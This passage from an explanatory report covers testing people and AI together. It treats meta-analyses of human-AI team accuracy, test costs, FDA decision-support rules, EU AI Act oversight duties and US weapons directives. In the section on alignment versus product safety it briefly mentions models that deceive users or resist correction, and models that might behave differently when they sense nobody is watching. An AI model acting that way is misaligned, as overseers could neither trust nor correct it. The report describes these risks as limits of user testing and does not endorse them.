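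Average results could easily hide this problem. If one prediction in ten were as misleading as the worst in the study and the rest were as good as the best, the middle of each range (a 108% loss and a 60% gain) would give an average change of roughly 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or a 43% improvement. A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the system without learning that nurses lose their ability to recognise an emergency in one case out of ten. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

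Most participants were undergraduates, who may defer to a machine more than experienced nurses do, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether this is so. Participants also had only ten cases to learn how reliable the predictions were, and no real patient to examine. The experiment is strong evidence that a misleading prediction can outweigh correct data on the same screen, but weaker evidence about how much harm this does on a ward.

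### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to combine results from different scales. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

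The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better alone, adding AI improved on both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks, shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
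| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By the joint-accuracy formula, people in the bird task must have been right on at least 63% of the pictures the AI got wrong, even if they were right on every picture it got right, since (0.90 − 0.73) ÷ 0.27 = 0.63. In the hotel-review task, people must have rejected at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, since 0.69 ÷ 0.73 is about 0.945. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

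The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI led to losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For creating text or images, the estimate was a gain (g = 0.19), though it could be due to chance. Displaying an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference on average, which fits the mixed results for confidence scores. Displays may still matter, because the average can include some explanations that help and others that harm.

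In an October 2026 update covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The newer studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, so the similar result suggests that the problem did not disappear when chatbots replaced older prediction software.

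However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the rest could not show whether people had lost some of its correct answers. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In this update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and so was having people and AI handle different parts of the work. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain the larger gains.

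People may add more when they converse with a model than when they only receive its advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B 39%. The researchers estimate that working with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone.

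Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks, models and participants, so the ability to reply may not be the reason for the contrast. Participants in the Oxford trial could also talk to their chatbots and still did worse than people with a search engine. But they had to decide which symptoms to mention and had no list of answers to choose from, whereas the people in Riedl and Weidmann's data were given a complete question.

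### Cost, and models that change

Tests with people are slower and more expensive than automatic ones. Kulveit and his co-authors propose three stages: automatic tests for every version of a model, simulated users while developers work on the design, and real participants when a product is close to release. The second stage can save money but cannot replace the third, because the simulated patients in the Oxford study did not predict well what people would find difficult.

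The cost also depends on what a test measures. A tester needs about 200 independent decisions per display to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that a new display raises a success rate from 80% to 90%. A developer could run that test in a few days with online volunteers. Detecting a small effect on patients' health takes far more people, about 139,000 by one Penda trial author's estimate. A company can therefore afford to test whether people notice and understand an output long before a test of whether it saves lives is affordable.

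*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would increase the number of decisions needed from 200 to about 330.

Models also change faster than trials finish. OpenAI had retired the model in the Oxford trial by the time the results drew press attention, and a provider may update a model during a study. The same guidelines advise researchers to fix the version they test and to check whether people in the control group are secretly using AI. Fixing the version makes the comparison fair, but the results may then apply to a model that is no longer available.

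The formula offers a partial answer. A developer can measure a new model's p automatically, then test with a small group whether a and b have changed. They may well change, because people tend to check a more accurate system less and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. But a fault in the interface can persist through many model upgrades. If a hospital hides advice behind a menu, doctors will have the same difficulty finding it after the model is upgraded.

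### Who takes part

Many experiments recruit students or paid online workers, who may differ from a product's users. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 21 human interaction evaluations and found that few had targeted a specific population or justified their choice of participants. In the 2026 update of the meta-analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so results from them may understate how much AI would help professionals.

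Skill at a task and skill at using AI are partly separate, so testers who choose participants for their expertise should also measure how well they use AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI could not be predicted from their ability to work alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* likewise found that teams' skill at answering quiz questions did not predict how well they used AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. A test with 20 skilled doctors could therefore give a misleading result if they happened to be unusually good or bad at using AI.

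### Alignment or product safety

Some failures in this field look like ordinary product faults, and there is a reasonable case for keeping them separate from misalignment. Misalignment usually means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. A menu that hides a correct answer involves no such fault in the model, and the hospital that bought the software may have designed the menu. If "misalignment" also covered poor interface design, the word would be less useful for describing models that deceive their users or resist correction. The remedies also differ, because a clearer display makes people more likely to follow a model, which is dangerous if the model is trying to mislead them.

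Kulveit and his co-authors respond to the related objection that studying how people work with AI belongs to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software. They reply that much of the work requires changing the models. A good assistant asks for missing information, expresses uncertainty and adapts to what its user knows, but most benchmarks reward confident, definitive answers. Developers who train models to score well on such benchmarks may be teaching them to communicate badly.

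This reply is strongest for chatbots, where the model controls much of its own interface, including the length, order and tone of an answer and whether to ask a question first. If its developers intended it to help people understand their symptoms, a correct diagnosis in the middle of a confusing list doesn't achieve what they intended. By contrast, Aegis had no influence over where the screens on the Vincennes showed altitude.

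A practical way to distinguish product faults from model faults is to ask what would have to change to prevent the harm. The hospital in San Francisco could have prevented the overdose by changing a default unit, without changing the software's dose calculations, so that was a product fault. When GPT-4o told a user with a severe headache to rest in a dark room, a better screen layout would hardly have helped. The model needed to ask whether the pain had come on suddenly, which developers can train it to do. Penda's alerts fall in between, because Penda's written instructions to GPT-4o set the threshold for a red alert, while its own software controlled when the alert appeared.

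A tester who gives people a model and watches what they do can find both kinds of failure without deciding in advance which to look for. But such a test can't replace alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well with 200 volunteers might behave differently when it has more access or when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, and the volunteers' good decisions in the test wouldn't reveal that.

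## What regulators and AI developers require

Few rules require anyone to observe people using an AI system before it goes into service. US regulators recommend such tests for medical devices, but many programs that advise doctors fall outside the device rules. From December 2027, EU law will require developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it, but it does not require a trial with users. The US military requires understandable interfaces for its autonomous weapons and, for some of them, a demonstration with operators. Developers of general-purpose chatbots largely decide for themselves whether to test with users.

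### Medical devices and use errors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a final round of user testing to find use errors. A use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, and causes or could cause harm. Results caused only by a device fault do not count.

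The doctor in San Francisco who typed "160" into a field set to mg/kg made a use error in this sense. The term does not imply carelessness. The manufacturer is supposed to find out what made the error likely and, if possible, change the design.

The manufacturer lists the tasks that could cause serious harm if a user got them wrong, then watches people attempt those tasks with the finished design in realistic conditions. Participants should resemble the real users and should not be the manufacturer's employees. Observers record errors, near misses and difficulties, and ask participants afterwards what went wrong.

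The 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, such as nurses or patients at home. If one user in ten makes a certain error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. For an error that one user in 100 makes, the chance is 14%. A test of this size would probably have exposed the confusing unit in San Francisco, but a session of an hour or two is too short to reveal alert fatigue.

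These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. In August, the FDA issued a new final version, also called *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Separate guidance covers when a manufacturer should send the agency its test results. RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* says the decision depends partly on the interface's history and complexity, and on how well existing measures control the risks.

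The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published a set of principles for AI in 2021. One is to focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, not only on the model alone. US regulations make this a requirement for software that helps doctors diagnose lesions that may be cancer, and the manufacturer must show that the people reading the images do better with the software. This requirement tests joint accuracy but covers only a narrow class of products.

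### Decision support that escapes review

In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software from FDA regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as a patient's record. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must also support or advise a health professional, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

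In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. Software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, counted as a device. One of the agency's reasons was that a single answer may make automation bias more likely.

The FDA relaxed this position on 6 January 2026. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency did not define that phrase or change its reading of the law. As DLA Piper (2026) explains, the FDA can therefore withdraw the leniency for a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary.

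The table shows the current regulatory status of several kinds of software. The first three examples come from CITI Program, a training provider, and assume that the software meets the remaining conditions.

| Software for health professionals | Position since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warnings about drug interactions and allergies | Usually not a device |
| Sets of standard orders that follow guidelines | Usually not a device |
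| Ranked list of possible diagnoses or treatments | Usually not a device |
| A single recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Draft report summary based on a radiologist's own findings | Need not meet device rules |
| Findings or measurements taken from the image itself | Device |

A company can usually sell the warnings in the first row, which clinicians override most of the time, without showing the FDA that anyone reads them. The draft summaries in the fifth row depend on a radiologist to correct them, but she may not notice what a fluent summary has left out. In *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, Hardian Health expects some of the new examples to affect the growing use of language models for summaries.

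The fourth condition is the weakest part of the arrangement because it concerns only what the developer intends the software to make possible. The developer does not have to show that clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation. In the Ohio State experiment, nurses and students had the patient's data in front of them and still followed misleading predictions.

The FDA's approach is defensible because forcing software to list several options when only one is sensible adds clutter, which itself causes people to miss warnings. Reviewing every drug warning would also slow the removal of bad ones. But the agency loosened its control without asking for evidence from users in exchange. On the same day, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

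The exemption covers only software for professionals. A chatbot for patients can still avoid device rules if its developer does not intend it to diagnose or treat disease, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended to do either. But people may use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for emergency patient triage. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article expressly includes the interface. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

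- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Most of this list addresses overreliance. Only the duty to make correct interpretation possible directly addresses the misreading of a correct output, and Article 14 does not mention people who ignore a system that is right. The San Francisco doctor, for example, overrode a correct warning with one click, so an override button would not have helped.

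Being aware of a bias may not prevent it. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment learned beforehand that the AI had used only the X-ray, but they still counted the same evidence twice. A provider could put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and claim to have met the requirement. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined measures before selling them, but it does not specify whether those measures must include what users do.

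These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New Application Dates High-Risk AI System Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products.

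The delay matters less for medical devices than for hiring or credit software, because the EU's existing device rules already require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account users' training and workplace.

### Operator interfaces in US weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Its definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction" alongside software errors and enemy jamming.

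The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by clearly separating the operator's actions from those the system will take itself. It must also give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A display that met these rules could have warned the officer who readied Patriot launchers in 2003 without realising they would then fire. The rules would not clearly have required an altitude arrow on the Vincennes, because an aircraft's climb is information about the target, not the status of the ship's own system.

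Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that its interface, training and doctrine have been shown to let operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is closer to a compulsory test of people and machine together than either the FDA's guidance or Article 14. However, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That is sensible for a policy covering everything from drones to ship defences, but it gives testers no set standard for deciding whether a weapon passes.

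Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify when they intercept missiles automatically. They would still have to meet the interface rules and go through realistic testing, but the three officials would not have to check the result. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

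The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, the targeting system in the Minab case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that lawmakers want rules for such tools after their extensive use in the war with Iran.

It is unclear whether the directive's 2023 text is still in force as written. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive, its first fixed review schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

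The memorandum calls for faster adoption, rigorous testing, reliable and controllable systems, and staff who know the systems' limits. But it defines responding to an AI incident as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, including malfunctions and attacks, which would not clearly cover a correct warning that nobody noticed. In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that only recommend targets.

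### What AI developers test with people

Developers' safety tests sometimes involve human participants, but mostly to measure whether a model could help someone cause a disaster. In an experiment OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked through tasks related to creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Accuracy was slightly higher with GPT-4, but the difference could have been due to chance. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests, describes a smaller trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

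These trials test a person and a model together, as Bean and colleagues did with medical questions, but here the desirable result is that the model doesn't help. If an awkward interface stops participants from using the model's knowledge, a medical assistant looks less useful, while a potential weapons assistant looks safer. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions, so the experiment measured what the model could contribute rather than how people fared with the public product.

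Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, which is hard to measure without human participants. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists several acceptable evaluation methods, including trials of how much a model helps people. Neither document focuses on users who misunderstand a correct answer.

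For that kind of failure, developers have relied more on grading replies. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The criteria can reward a model for asking about missing symptoms or explaining things clearly, but they cannot measure whether a frightened person at home would answer the question or follow the explanation.

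Some developers have studied interfaces in separate research. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and measured their loneliness and emotional dependence. The voices at first seemed better than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Other examples are Google's redesign of its health chatbot and OpenAI's 2025 study with Penda. So the companies know how to run these tests, but the experiments were research projects, and no release depended on their results.

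All of these examples date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have tested later models differently.

### Developer or deployer

One argument for requiring developers to test with users before release is that they can run larger tests than small customers can. A tester needs about 300 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an error that one user in 100 makes. A large AI company can recruit that many in days, while a small clinic may not have 300 staff. If the error comes from how a model words its answers, one test by the developer could also spare thousands of customers from having to discover the problem separately.

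Developers control things that their customers cannot easily change, such as a model's tendency to add wrong diagnoses to a correct one. With a consumer chatbot, there is often no other company that could do the testing. OpenAI both built ChatGPT Health and offered it to the public, so it would be responsible for testing even if that duty fell to the deployer.

The case for leaving tests to deployers is that many failures arise from local details. UCSF's default unit and its rule about rounding doses contributed to the overdose, and the software's developer could hardly have reproduced that combination in a laboratory. Penda's clinicians needed advice that matched the drugs in stock in Nairobi. A developer that sells access to a general model may not know that a customer has put its answers in a pop-up. Requiring the developer to test every use would delay products that help people, and the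 results would be little help in judging the next customer's screen.

Article 14 requires the provider to build in some oversight measures and identify others for the deployer to carry out. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The FDA, by contrast, puts the main burden on the manufacturer.

The most practical rule is probably that whoever can change a feature should test it. A model's developer would test whether people understand its answers in a plain chat window. A company that builds a medical product on the model would test the product's alerts and menus. A hospital would check its default settings and monitor how often staff override warnings.

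Under any such division, each party can leave the work to another, much as Patriot's developers left it to operators to catch wrong classifications. A hospital buying software can guard against this by asking for the results of tests with clinicians as well as the model's accuracy, and for the right to see new results whenever the vendor changes the model.
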